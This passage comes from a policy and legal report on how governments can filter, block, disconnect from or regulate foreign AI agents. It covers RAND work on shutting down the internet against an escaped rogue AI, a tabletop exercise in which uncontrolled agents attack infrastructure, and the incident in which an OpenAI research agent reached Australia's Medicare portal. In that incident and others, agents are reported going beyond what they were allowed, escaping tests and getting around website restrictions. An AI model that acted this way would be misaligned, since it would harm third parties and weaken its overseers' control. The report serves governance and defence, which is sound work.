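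Russia has relied more on making foreign services unpleasant to use. In June 2025 Cloudflare reported that Russian internet providers were cutting off connections to websites that use its network after the first 16 kilobytes, which is too little to load most pages. People tend to give up on a site that barely works, but a foreign agent might keep trying, since nobody is sitting in front of it.

Russia has also introduced an allowlist. Since 2025, when the authorities have shut down mobile internet in a region, phones there have often been able to reach only an approved set of mostly Russian services. This is close to the strictest filter in the table, but it limits what Russians can reach from their phones and does not stop an agent in Ireland from opening a Russian website.

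### Walls that keep data in

*The National Security Internet* (Chander, 2026) argues that governments now put up national firewalls mainly to keep their citizens' data from leaving, whereas China built its firewall to keep foreign information out. The United States and the European Union have joined China in putting up barriers. Many governments now want data stored on a server at home and the server owned by a local company, because a foreign owner could still reach the data. Chander calls this combination "data localization squared". The best-known example is the American law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned.

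China's rules have gone through several versions:

1. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires operators of "critical information infrastructure" to store personal and important data in China, and to pass a security assessment before sending it abroad.
2. Measures adopted in 2022 extended the assessment to other companies, such as any that held personal information on more than a million people or had sent abroad the data of more than 100,000.
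3. In March 2024, after businesses complained, the regulator exempted transfers that concern fewer than 100,000 people and those needed to carry out a contract or manage staff.

These walls consist mostly of legal duties. Chander worked from laws and six case studies, including TikTok, connected cars and AI models, so the article is good evidence of what governments demand from companies. It does not show that equipment at the boundary now searches outgoing traffic for personal data, and encryption would make such searches very difficult. *CensorLess* shows that the older filters remain in use alongside the new walls.

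Rules on outgoing data suit agents better than filters on incoming requests do. Each request an agent sends is short, but the reply carries information out of the country, which may worry a government. The website's operator knows what the reply contains, and a law can make the operator responsible for it. A single hotel booking would probably qualify for China's exemption for contracts, but copying the records of 200,000 patients would not, and a hospital that let an agent do so would have to justify it.

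Chander doubts that the walls achieve enough to justify the harm they do. A foreign government can still hack a local server, recruit a spy or buy the data from a broker. The walls also reduce competition and trade, and encourage other countries to retaliate. The same objection applies to agents. If a rule kept a Chinese hotel from dealing with an American booking agent, the hotel would lose customers, but a spy could still collect the same web pages through a home connection in Shanghai.

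### Does any state block foreign agents as a class?

A limited search of news reports in early December 2026 found no state that blocks foreign AI agents as a class. The search could have missed measures that governments never announced or that only local media covered.

Russia came closest, with draft rules that would have let the authorities restrict or ban services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini if they did not meet national requirements, according to CADE's *Russia proposes powers to restrict or ban foreign AI tools*. The public consultation ran from 18 March to 15 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology legislation. A presidential council on civil law criticised other parts of the draft, and the text that the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, adopted in July no longer contained a ban on cross-border AI, according to the law firm Denuo's *State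 Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The adopted text still lets the government shut foreign models out of parts of the economy by deciding where only "sovereign" or "national" models are allowed. Both kinds must be developed by a Russian company, and user requests must stay in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. Most of the law was due to take effect on 1 September. Lidings' *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, another law firm's guide, warns that if a company gives personal data to a foreign AI model, this may also count as a cross-border transfer that it has to report to Roskomnadzor.

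Even the abandoned ban targeted services that Russians use, and would not have stopped a foreign agent from visiting a Russian online shop. AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that Chinese officials met leading technology firms to discuss restricting foreigners' access to the country's most advanced models. Such restrictions would affect which models foreign operators could use without changing which Chinese websites their agents could open.

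### Shielding only government sites

A government worried about incidents like the one at the Medicare portal could protect its own websites without restricting the rest of the country's traffic. *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (2026) distinguishes censorship on the path, by internet providers or national firewalls, from blocking at the destination, where the server refuses the visitor's request. Because the server can read the request, it can block a whole connection or only certain pages, based on the request's headers as well as the visitor's IP address.

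Services Australia could, for example, have left its published statistics open to the world but accepted queries to the underlying database only from Australian addresses. Nobody would have needed to inspect other people's traffic. Location databases rarely get the country of an ordinary connection wrong, and an Australian blocked by mistake could have logged in or telephoned. The restriction would mainly have disadvantaged Australians travelling abroad and foreign researchers and journalists.

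Such a rule would have stopped the requests that reached American and Canadian government sites through a Portuguese web archive, unless the agents had found a relay in the right country. It would also have prevented the archive from saving pages that people may later want to check.

A country rule is therefore most useful as a temporary measure. An agency under attack could admit only domestic addresses for a few hours while its staff look for the flaw. Requiring a login for files that were never meant to be public protects them from domestic as well as foreign attackers, and doesn't inconvenience people who only want the statistics.

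### RAND's study of a global shutdown

All of these measures require a government to know roughly what it wants to stop. If agents were spreading from machine to machine and doing serious damage, the government might consider cutting connections altogether.

Governments have disconnected their countries from the internet before. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to neighbouring networks which blocks of addresses they can reach. A government can order its networks to withdraw these announcements, which leaves the rest of the world with no route to them. Hall and colleagues give the examples of Myanmar in 2007, Egypt and Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2012. In each case, the government was trying to control its own people during unrest.

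Shutting down the internet everywhere would be much harder. Vermeer (2025) examined this option for RAND, an American research organisation, in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. Vermeer assumes that an AI has escaped human control, has spread around the world or soon will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. He considers three options for the United States to act alone, at short notice and with global effect. These are shutting down the internet, setting off nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and using AI tools built to compete with the rogue AI for computers or to hunt it down.

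Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet.

If all the largest backbone networks withdrew their BGP route announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. To cause this, the United States would need to control almost all of these networks at the same time, and most of them are probably based elsewhere. Monitoring systems would detect the change and might reverse it automatically. The US could instead try to exploit the cryptographic certificates in BGPSec, a more secure version of BGP, but few networks use it.

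**Shutting down the domain name system.** The DNS has 13 root servers at the top, with nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Twelve organisations operate them, nine based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer thinks this might be the more manageable option. But other DNS servers keep copies of the answers, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI could also save the IP addresses it needed and connect without the DNS.

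**Disconnecting cables and exchange points.** Exchange points are buildings where networks connect. By one count there are more than 1,500 of them, and there are over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. A complete cut would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and even then private links and satellites would carry some data.

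Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to remove it from every infected machine without using the internet. Vermeer recommends that governments plan and coordinate before a crisis, and stresses preventing one.

Much of this pessimism depends on how capable the AI is. Vermeer supposes that it might configure new routes through networks it controls, which is far beyond what the agents in the 2026 incidents did when they sent requests through a public web archive. Where the model runs also matters. An agent on a rented browser in Ireland stops as soon as it loses contact with its model in the United States, but a copy that carries its own model can continue on whatever machine it has reached. A shutdown would work best against agents that rely on a remote model, but the operator could stop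 those much more easily by switching off the model.

The paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as dividing up networks or cutting power to a data centre. Its conclusion about a global shutdown is therefore of little help in judging whether one country could usefully disconnect itself. Most of the obstacles are smaller for a single country, because its government can give orders to the networks on its own territory. Vermeer notes that coercing all the American backbone networks might isolate the United States from the rest of the world.

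### An attack with no known author

RAND also tested how officials might decide. In *Infinite Potential* (2025), Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues report on four runs of a two-hour exercise that began in spring 2025. Participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. The first run had two officials among 14 people, while the last had only officials.

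In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Reports of similar attacks are coming in from around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, investigators have confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

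In the first turn, participants' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | What participants wanted to do | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Adversary |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| Uncontrolled AI agents | Lock down networks quickly, before the agents spread further | Essential partner |

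The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, and choosing the wrong response could be worse than waiting. If agents had caused the attack, a military build-up near Taiwan would antagonise China, whose cooperation the United States would need most, and the agents would keep spreading.

Participants also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They were much less sure about a wide shutdown. In every run they questioned whether the government could carry one out, and they asked for ways to switch off only the riskiest systems.

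Smith and colleagues designed the exercise to reveal what officials would want to know, and it is more useful for that than as a forecast. RAND wrote the attack, chose its cause and revealed it after a week. Real investigators might need much longer to find the cause. OpenAI needed almost two months to document its agent's access to the Medicare portal, even though it had the agent's records. Officials in a real crisis could easily have to decide whether to disconnect before they know the cause, as in the exercise's first turn.

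### Preparing to disconnect part of a country

Without a plan, a government may have to choose between leaving everything connected and improvising a cut whose effects nobody has checked. With a plan, it could first isolate a single data centre, then block one operator's addresses, then block foreign traffic on government networks and, at the extreme, cut most of the country's links abroad. Vermeer's advice to coordinate in advance and the participants' request for a list of systems to unplug both support preparing such a plan.

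Neither RAND study quantifies the harm that disconnecting would do to hospitals or payment systems. Vermeer expects a shutdown without preparation to cause massive economic harm and significant harm to people's well-being. Participants in the exercise had no estimates of the side effects and asked for them.

Cutting a country's connections to foreign networks can break domestic services in foreseeable ways. A hospital may keep its patient records in a foreign cloud, or use a domestic system that checks staff passwords through a server abroad. A card payment in a local shop may need approval from a computer in another country. Even a website hosted in the visitor's own city can fail to load if it depends on a foreign content delivery network. Staff would discover some of these dependencies only when they broke, which is a strong reason to test a cut on one agency or hospital at a quiet time.

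Cutting foreign links could also disable the response. Security staff need software fixes, many of which come from abroad, and they need to talk to the model's developer. Australia learned of the Medicare access from an American company's email, which might not have arrived if the country had already cut its foreign links. The people who could switch the agents off might also be abroad and unaware that anything was wrong. Participants in one run of the RAND exercise asked for secure communications that would survive a compromised telephone network, and participants in all four runs wanted backups for services such as finance, food and health care.

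Suppose cutting a country's foreign connections for a day would do a tenth as much damage as the attack it was meant to stop. The cut is then worth making only if it has more than a 10% chance of working. For it to work, the diagnosis has to be right, the agents have to depend on links abroad, and the cut has to be complete enough to stop them. If each of these conditions has an independent 50% chance of being met, the cut has a 12.5% chance of working, which barely justifies it. If the agents have already copied themselves onto domestic machines, the cut is not justified.

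Isolating one suspect data centre is a much easier decision than a national cut. If it did a thousandth as much damage as the attack, it would be worth doing with any chance above one in a thousand of stopping the attack, and officials could act before they knew who was responsible. It is therefore best to prepare for small cuts by keeping an up-to-date list of what each data centre supports, a contact who answers at night, and manual backups for whatever would stop working. A government that also wants the option of a national cut would need to keep chosen links open for hospitals, payments and contact with foreign developers. An agent could try to use those links too, so they would need to carry as little other traffic as possible.

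Reconnecting may be the hardest part to plan. A cut contains agents but does not remove them, so any surviving copies could resume when the links returned, and nobody could be certain that none were left. Officials who waited for certainty might never reconnect, and the harm to hospitals and shops would grow each day. A plan could make the cut expire after a fixed period, such as 24 hours, unless someone with authority renewed it. It could also restore the most important services first, while staff watched for the attack to start again.

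## What international law permits and requires

International law mostly binds states rather than companies. A state that blocks foreign AI agents affects people and companies in other countries, and it may have promised those countries that it would not block them. A state whose companies send agents abroad may also have obligations to the countries those agents reach, including responsibility for the traffic.

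### A state's power over its own networks

Sovereignty gives a state authority over the cables, routers and servers on its territory, and over the companies that run them. Almost every state belongs to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose constitution lets members cut off private communications that appear dangerous to national security or contrary to their laws. A member may also suspend its incoming or outgoing international service if it immediately notifies the others.

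No general rule of international law gives a foreign AI agent or its operator a right to enter. Japan, for example, needs no special permission to turn away an American AI booking agent. The limits on a state's power to refuse entry come mainly from treaties on trade and human rights.

### What trade agreements rule out

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), an annex to the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, binds all WTO members. Each member lists the service sectors it agrees to open and any conditions. In those sectors, it may not cap the number of suppliers or their output (market access), and it must treat foreign services and suppliers no worse than its own "like" ones (national treatment).

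GATS covers four ways of supplying a service abroad (Kyvik Nordas 2021, *Services Trade Governance in the Digital Economy*). The service alone can cross the border, for instance over a network. The customer can travel to the supplier, the supplier can set up a business in the customer's country, or the supplier can travel to the customer. An agent service sold over the internet normally falls in the first category.

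The customer's location therefore matters. When somebody in Tokyo subscribes to an American booking agent, its operator is selling a service into Japan, and a Japanese block restricts that trade. In the hotel booking example, the user is in Brazil, so the operator is selling to Brazil and the Japanese hotel is the exporter. The United States would have a weaker complaint if Japan blocked that agent, unless the operator also sold the hotel something, such as bookings for a commission. The agents that collected statistics in 2026 supplied no service to anybody in the countries they visited. Trade law is most relevant to blocks on services that residents use, and national filters are also best at enforcing those blocks.

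In the leading case, *US–Gambling* (2005), Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws that kept out its online betting companies. The WTO Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, found that the United States had opened its gambling sector. It held that a ban on remote supply limits both the number of suppliers and their output, so three federal laws broke the market-access rule.

An American Society of International Law analysis notes that this reasoning also covers rules on how companies supply a service, such as a rule that gambling must take place face to face, even if domestic companies must follow them too. A law that required a human to make every travel booking might then count as a banned quota, even if it never mentioned foreigners. *A Gambling Paradox* argues that a "zero-quota" is not a quota if it applies regardless of where a service comes from. That reading seems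 more sensible, because otherwise a state that opens a sector would need an exception to ban any dangerous method of working in it. But a future panel would probably start from the Appellate Body's decision.

It is also unclear which trade commitments cover an agent. Soprana (2022), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, finds that GATS applies to AI policies that affect trade in services, but that how strongly it limits those policies may depend on how AI-powered services are classified. The booking agent could count as a travel agency or as data processing, and a country may have opened only one of these sectors. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* treats even the question of whether generative AI is a good or a service as unresolved.

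### Exceptions for public order and security

A state that breaks one of its GATS commitments can still rely on an exception. GATS allows measures necessary to maintain public order, but only against "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. It also allows measures necessary to enforce laws that are consistent with the agreement, including laws on fraud, privacy and safety. The state must not use these measures for arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination, or as disguised protectionism.

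In *US–Gambling*, the Appellate Body accepted that the American bans were necessary to protect public morals or public order. The defence failed because another American law, on horse racing, appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets, and the United States had not shown that its bans applied to those companies too. A country that blocked foreign agents for storing passwords could lose for the same reason if it let its own companies' agents store them.

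The Appellate Body also rejected the panel's view that the United States should have consulted Antigua before it could call the bans necessary. This helps a state under attack, which may have no time to negotiate with the operator's government before blocking an address.

GATS has a separate exception for action that a state "considers necessary" for its essential security interests. It covers only military supply, nuclear materials, and war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia interpreted the same wording in the agreement on goods and held that it could review whether such an emergency existed. One company's stray agent would hardly qualify, but repeated attacks during a military crisis might. *Revisiting the Public Moral/Order and the Security Exceptions Under the GATS*, by Weber and Baisch, describes a growing tendency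 to justify trade barriers with the GATS exceptions.

Newer agreements protect data flows directly. Under the US–Japan Digital Trade Agreement, in force since 2020, neither country may restrict cross-border transfers of information for a covered company's business unless the restriction is necessary for a legitimate public policy objective and does not discriminate unjustifiably. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement whose members include Japan, Australia and Canada, has a similar clause.

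These clauses do not depend on a list of opened sectors, so they could protect an agent service that GATS does not. But both agreements also give governments more freedom on security than GATS does. They allow any measure a government considers necessary for its essential security, while GATS allows such measures only in listed circumstances.

Enforcement under GATS is weak. Arbitrators eventually allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but the United States still did not open its market. The Appellate Body has also lacked enough members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can often stall the case by appealing.

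### Is an agent's service "like" a person's?

Suppose a country lets human travel agents book rooms online but forbids AI agents from doing so, and nearly all the AI agents are foreign. Whether this breaks the national treatment rule depends partly on whether booking by humans and booking by AI agents count as "like" services.

The case for likeness is that the two services compete for the same customers, and competition is central to how WTO tribunals assess likeness. A customer who wants a room in Kyoto for two nights gets the same room through either service. Treating each new method of providing a service as a new service would also let a state avoid its earlier commitments whenever technology changed.

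The case against treating AI agents and human suppliers as alike is that how a service is performed is often part of what the customer buys. Kyvik Nordas notes that services regulation tends to fall on the supplier rather than the product. A human travel agent can lose a licence and cannot make 200,000 requests in a day, while a malicious web page can hijack an AI agent and make it send a customer's passport details to a thief. GATS compares suppliers as well as services, so these differences carry some weight.

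GATS does not settle how to judge whether services are "like". The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *"Likeness" under GATS Article XVII* (2006) lists reasons why likeness is harder to judge for services than for goods, among them that services are intangible and difficult to separate from their production. Both reasons apply strongly to agents.

For routine bookings, the better argument is that the services are "like". The state can still raise the danger of hijacking under the exceptions, where it has to show that its measure is necessary. If the services were not "like", it could favour its own travel agents without giving any reason. The comparison with people also matters less when a state blocks foreign AI agents and admits identical domestic ones, because it is then treating two AI services differently and would find it very hard to deny that they are alike.

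### Human-rights tests for a block

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone's freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". An AI agent has no such right, but its user does, and so do other people whose connections a block interrupts. The treaty binds most states, though China has signed it without ratifying it. A restriction has to pass three tests:

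- **Legality.** A public law must authorise the block and be precise enough for people to know what it covers. A secret order telling network operators to drop "suspicious agent traffic" would fail.
- **Necessity.** The block must serve an aim that the treaty recognises, such as national security, public order or the rights of others. Sheltering a local booking company from competition is not one of them.
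- **Proportionality.** The state must choose the least intrusive measure that works, and the harm must not outweigh the benefit. If a login or a rate limit would protect a website, a national block is hard to defend.

The European Court of Human Rights applied similar tests under its own convention in *Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020). Vladimir Kharitonov ran a website about electronic publishing that shared an IP address with a banned site. Russia blocked the address, and the court found that this violated his freedom of expression. Blocking a shared cloud address to stop one agent could violate other customers' rights in the same way. A national filter whose alarms were mostly false would probably also fail these tests, even if a clear law authorized it.

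Human-rights law can also require states to act. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, which summarises a Partnership on AI policy brief, explains that states must respect people's rights and also protect them from interference by others. If a government knew a foreign agent was copying patients' records from public hospitals and left the records exposed, it could fail in its duty to protect the patients' privacy.

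### When a state answers for an agent

A state is responsible under international law for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The UN's International Law Commission set out the general rules in 2001. Under these rules, a state's conduct includes that of its organs, such as ministries and armed forces, even when they exceed their instructions. It also includes the conduct of private parties acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

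The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so the conduct of its stray agents is very probably attributable to Britain, even though nobody told them to leave the test. An agent is not an official, and in that sense Just Security is right that agents' actions "are not directly attributable to a state", but a state cannot avoid responsibility by having an official launch an agent. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) likewise hold that states remain responsible for the cyber operations they deploy, in *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment.

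A private company's home state is not responsible for what the company's AI agents do merely because it registers the company, regulates it or buys its products. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for everything the Contra rebels did, even though it had financed, trained and equipped them. To be responsible, it would have needed effective control of the particular operations. The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva warns in *Cyber Operations, Artificial Intelligence and the Law of State Responsibility* that states may therefore escape responsibility for harmful AI operations that they finance or benefit from.

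The Medicare access falls far short of this test. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* (2026) notes that nobody has suggested that Washington or OpenAI ordered it.

Even when conduct can be attributed to a state, lawyers disagree about which obligation an intrusion breaks. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026), a state can violate another's sovereignty by infringing its territorial integrity or by interfering with its inherently governmental functions. Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) attributes the dispute to the fact that a binding rule would protect a state from foreign intrusions but also restrict its own operations abroad.

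EJIL: Talk! also raises the question of whether a violation requires intent. Its example is a state's defensive AI model that interferes with another state without its operators' knowledge. Requiring intent would let governments avoid responsibility by giving agents broad goals and little supervision, but without that requirement they might have to answer for accidents that nobody could have foreseen. According to Just Security, state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm. This gives victims some protection, because after the incidents of 2026 a government could hardly claim that it couldn't have foreseen an agent trying to get around a website's restrictions.

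### The disputed duty to stop known harm

A state may still be responsible for its own failure to stop a private company. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), British warships hit mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice did not decide who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights.

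Applied to agents, the argument runs as follows:

1. The home state knew that agents on its territory were harming another state.
2. It had the capacity to stop them or reduce the harm.
3. The harm was serious and affected a right of the other state.
4. It failed to take reasonable steps.
5. So it broke its duty of due diligence.

The state would answer for its own inaction, which is why nobody needs to show that it controlled the company.

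Governments disagree about whether this duty applies in cyberspace. Japan and France accept it, while Britain and Israel have said there is too little state practice to establish it. UN members have agreed on a similar norm, but only as voluntary guidance. Just Security says the duty "arguably" exists.

The state's knowledge is the easiest premise to dispute. A detailed warning should be enough to establish it, but it is less clear when a state "should have known". A duty to find every harmful agent would push governments to monitor all their networks, which would bring false alarms and loss of privacy. The Partnership on AI's version of the duty is demanding because it requires states to try to prevent or mitigate harms that agents might cause, including harm to companies and individuals abroad. A claim based on the narrower *Corfu Channel* version would be safer.

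A state's capacity to control an agent is easier to show when the agent runs on a company's own servers than when it uses an open-weight model on an unknown person's computer. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe an American export-control order in 2026 that required Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, which effectively disabled them for all customers. A government that can enforce such an order would struggle to deny that it could make a company keep its agents away from one website, provided its law gave it the power.

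The fourth premise concerns the home state's effort. The state could have met its duty by promptly ordering the company to stop, even if some copies kept running elsewhere.

### A flooded foreign ministry

Suppose a company's agents send 200,000 requests in one day to a foreign ministry's website and probe it for security flaws. The passport appointment system fails for six hours, but the agents obtain no private files. A week earlier, the target state had told the company's home state about smaller bursts of the same traffic.

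The target state may block the agents immediately, because they are not supplying a service to anyone there and GATS does not cover services that a government supplies in the exercise of its authority. Temporarily blocking the company's IP addresses from the ministry's website should also pass the human-rights tests, if people can still telephone the ministry. Blocking the company's cloud provider nationwide would probably fail those tests and might break trade commitments to the provider's home state.

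A claim against the home state is harder. The company is not a state organ and nothing suggests that the government directed it, so the claim would have to rest on due diligence. A warning that named the company and listed times, addresses and sample requests would be much better evidence that the state knew than a complaint about suspicious traffic. If the servers are in the home state, it probably had the capacity to act. A week was enough time to ask the company to stop, though perhaps not to get a court order.

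The claim is weakest on harm. Diplomacy is an inherently governmental function, but losing a few hours of passport appointments may be too minor to count, and the probes failed. The claim would be much stronger if the agents had read diplomatic messages or if the flood had continued for weeks after the warning.

The target state's options depend on how much of this it can prove.

| Response | Must the home state have broken international law? | Main limits |
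|---|---|---|
| Block or limit the traffic at home | No | Trade and human-rights treaties |
| Protest, expel a diplomat or cancel talks | No | Any specific treaty promise |
| Prosecute or sue the company | No | Jurisdiction, evidence and help from abroad |
| Take countermeasures | Yes | Proportionality and the other conditions below |
| Use force in self-defence | An armed attack is necessary | Force must be necessary and proportionate |

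A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful but is allowed because another state broke the law first. The target state could, for example, suspend a data-sharing treaty with the home state, or disrupt the company's servers there if the harm was serious enough. The aim must be to make the home state comply, not to punish it. The target state must normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. The measure must be proportionate and, where possible, reversible. It must not involve force, and it must end once the home state complies.

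Countermeasures are risky when attribution is uncertain, because a state that takes them on a mistaken belief breaks the law. If the target state were 80% sure of each of the first four premises, and they were independent, it would be only 41% sure of the conclusion. It would also have to be confident that the traffic came from the company, not from someone who had stolen its signing key. The state needs much less certainty to block the traffic, repair the website or protest.

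A state can also plead necessity, which can excuse an otherwise unlawful act without proof that the other state was at fault. The plea requires a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest, and a failed appointment system does not meet that standard.

A state may not use force in response to cross-border traffic from autonomous AI agents. *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (Terranova, 2023) discusses the controversial doctrine that a state may use force against a private group abroad if the host state is "unwilling or unable" to deal with it. Even that doctrine requires the group to have carried out an armed attack.

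### Gaps in existing law

*AI Agents & Global Governance*, a September 2025 Partnership on AI brief summarised by Just Security, argues that existing law gives governments much of what they need. It names weak enforcement, unclear liability and conflicting national rules as the main gaps. The UN Security Council is often deadlocked, and companies' human-rights commitments are voluntary. Just Security also proposes a UN special rapporteur on AI and human rights, who could clarify how the rules apply to agents but could not enforce them.

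The brief may overstate what the rules cover. The Just Security summary lists agriculture, transport and financial services among the governmental functions that international law protects, even where private companies provide them. Many states would not accept such a long list, and under a shorter one, an attack on a private bank might not violate sovereignty.

Csernatoni and Pawlak put more weight on proof, noting that agents can produce false signals about who is behind an operation and that one person can run many agents. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, 17,000 people were behind 1.5 million agent accounts. They also find gaps in EU law. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, and governments may develop their most dangerous agents for those purposes. EU certification concentrates on products before sale, although an agent's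 behaviour can change afterwards.

Two recommended measures could make the due diligence argument easier to prove: shared channels for reporting unusual agent behaviour, and clear legal authority to cut hostile actors off from computing, hosting and payment services. A report through an official channel would establish when the home state knew about the agents, and a government with legal authority to cut them off could not claim that it lacked the power.

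## Placing duties on foreign developers and operators

A government can also regulate the companies that send the traffic instead of the traffic itself. It can require them to keep their agents under control, report what goes wrong, and let outsiders test their models. A company has records of its own agents' requests, so these duties avoid much of the guesswork in filtering. But many of the companies are abroad, and the duties achieve little unless the government can enforce them.

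### Hooks for reaching a company abroad

A law has extraterritorial reach if it applies to people or conduct outside the country that made it. International law lets a state write such a law when the state has a genuine connection to the conduct, but rarely lets the state enforce it in another state's territory. Australia can make it a crime for a company in San Francisco to break into a server in Canberra, but Australian police would still need American consent to search the company's offices.

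Lawyers call the connection a hook. Some hooks also give the state something to seize or withhold.

| Hook | Whom it reaches | What the state can do if they refuse to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on its territory | Anyone whose agent does damage there | Bring charges or a claim, then ask another country for help |
| Local customers | Companies that sell there, even without an office | Fine them, or order local payment companies to stop serving them |
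| Local office | Companies with staff or property there | Search the office, question staff, seize assets |
| Data centres | Companies that train or run models there | Inspect the machines or have the host switch them off |
| Market access | Companies that want to sell there | Refuse or withdraw permission |

Australia already regulates AI services on the basis of their local customers. Since 9 March 2026, AI services there have had to keep under-18s away from explicit content or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million, according to a Reuters report relayed by Sen (2026) in *After Social Media, Australia Vows Crackdown On AI Services*. OpenAI's *The Australian Online Safety Act* gives Australians a form for reporting the company if they think it is breaking the country's online safety law. In May, the Australian Government (2026) proposed a broader duty of care that would require online services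 to guard against foreseeable serious harm to their users.

None of this would have helped the operator of the Medicare portal that an OpenAI agent broke into in June, because the operator was not OpenAI's customer. A law on agent traffic has to protect third parties who never chose to deal with the company behind the agent.

### The review of the OpenAI incident

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) reviewed how the government had handled the incident. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* came out on 24 September 2026, the day the public learned of the access. The government released the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them. It initially withheld the full report, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).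 The department has since put a report on its website.

PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* criticises both OpenAI and the government. It calls OpenAI's cooperation after the first disclosure constructive, but finds that "the initial timeliness and method of disclosure were inadequate". The government had good, tested procedures for malicious cyberattacks, but they were not designed for an unintended intrusion by a company's own research agent. Officials were unsure how new the problem was, so nobody considered its wider consequences early on. This may help explain why the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

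Several of the recommendations concern foreign companies:

- Recommendation 2 is to keep encouraging leading AI companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia, "to maximise leverage" with them.
- Recommendation 3 is to consider mandatory reporting, with time limits, of AI safety problems such as misaligned behaviour (an AI system acting against its developer's intentions).
- Recommendation 4 is to explore ways to support prompt reporting of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for those who disclose them.
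- Recommendation 8 is to consider new criminal offences, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

Recommendation 2 is meant to create leverage over foreign developers and operators. Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, similarly argued that a regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the supply chain for advanced AI. So (2026) reports in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* that she wants to attract the computers used for training and sees the country's copyright arrangements as the main barrier. Companies can also gain leverage over governments. A government that has courted a company's data centre may hesitate to fine the company, which can threaten to build the next one elsewhere.

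OpenAI has engaged with Australia despite being based overseas. On 28 September, it apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not.

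### What Australia has announced, and what is law

On 10 November Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator and six duties for frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models. They would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- notify the government quickly of incidents;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
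- maintain and publish their safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

The regulator could impose "significant penalties", and the existing AI Safety Institute would test the models.

None of these duties is law yet. The government "has established" the regulator, according to So, but the regulator depends on future legislation, as Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports. The recommendations impose no reporting rule and set no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. It has not said how large the penalties would be, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

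EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) describes the duties as applying to companies that want to operate in Australia, so the plan depends on market access. This suits the Medicare case better than a rule about customers would, because OpenAI sells ChatGPT in Australia and the government could make those sales conditional on how the company runs its internal research as well.

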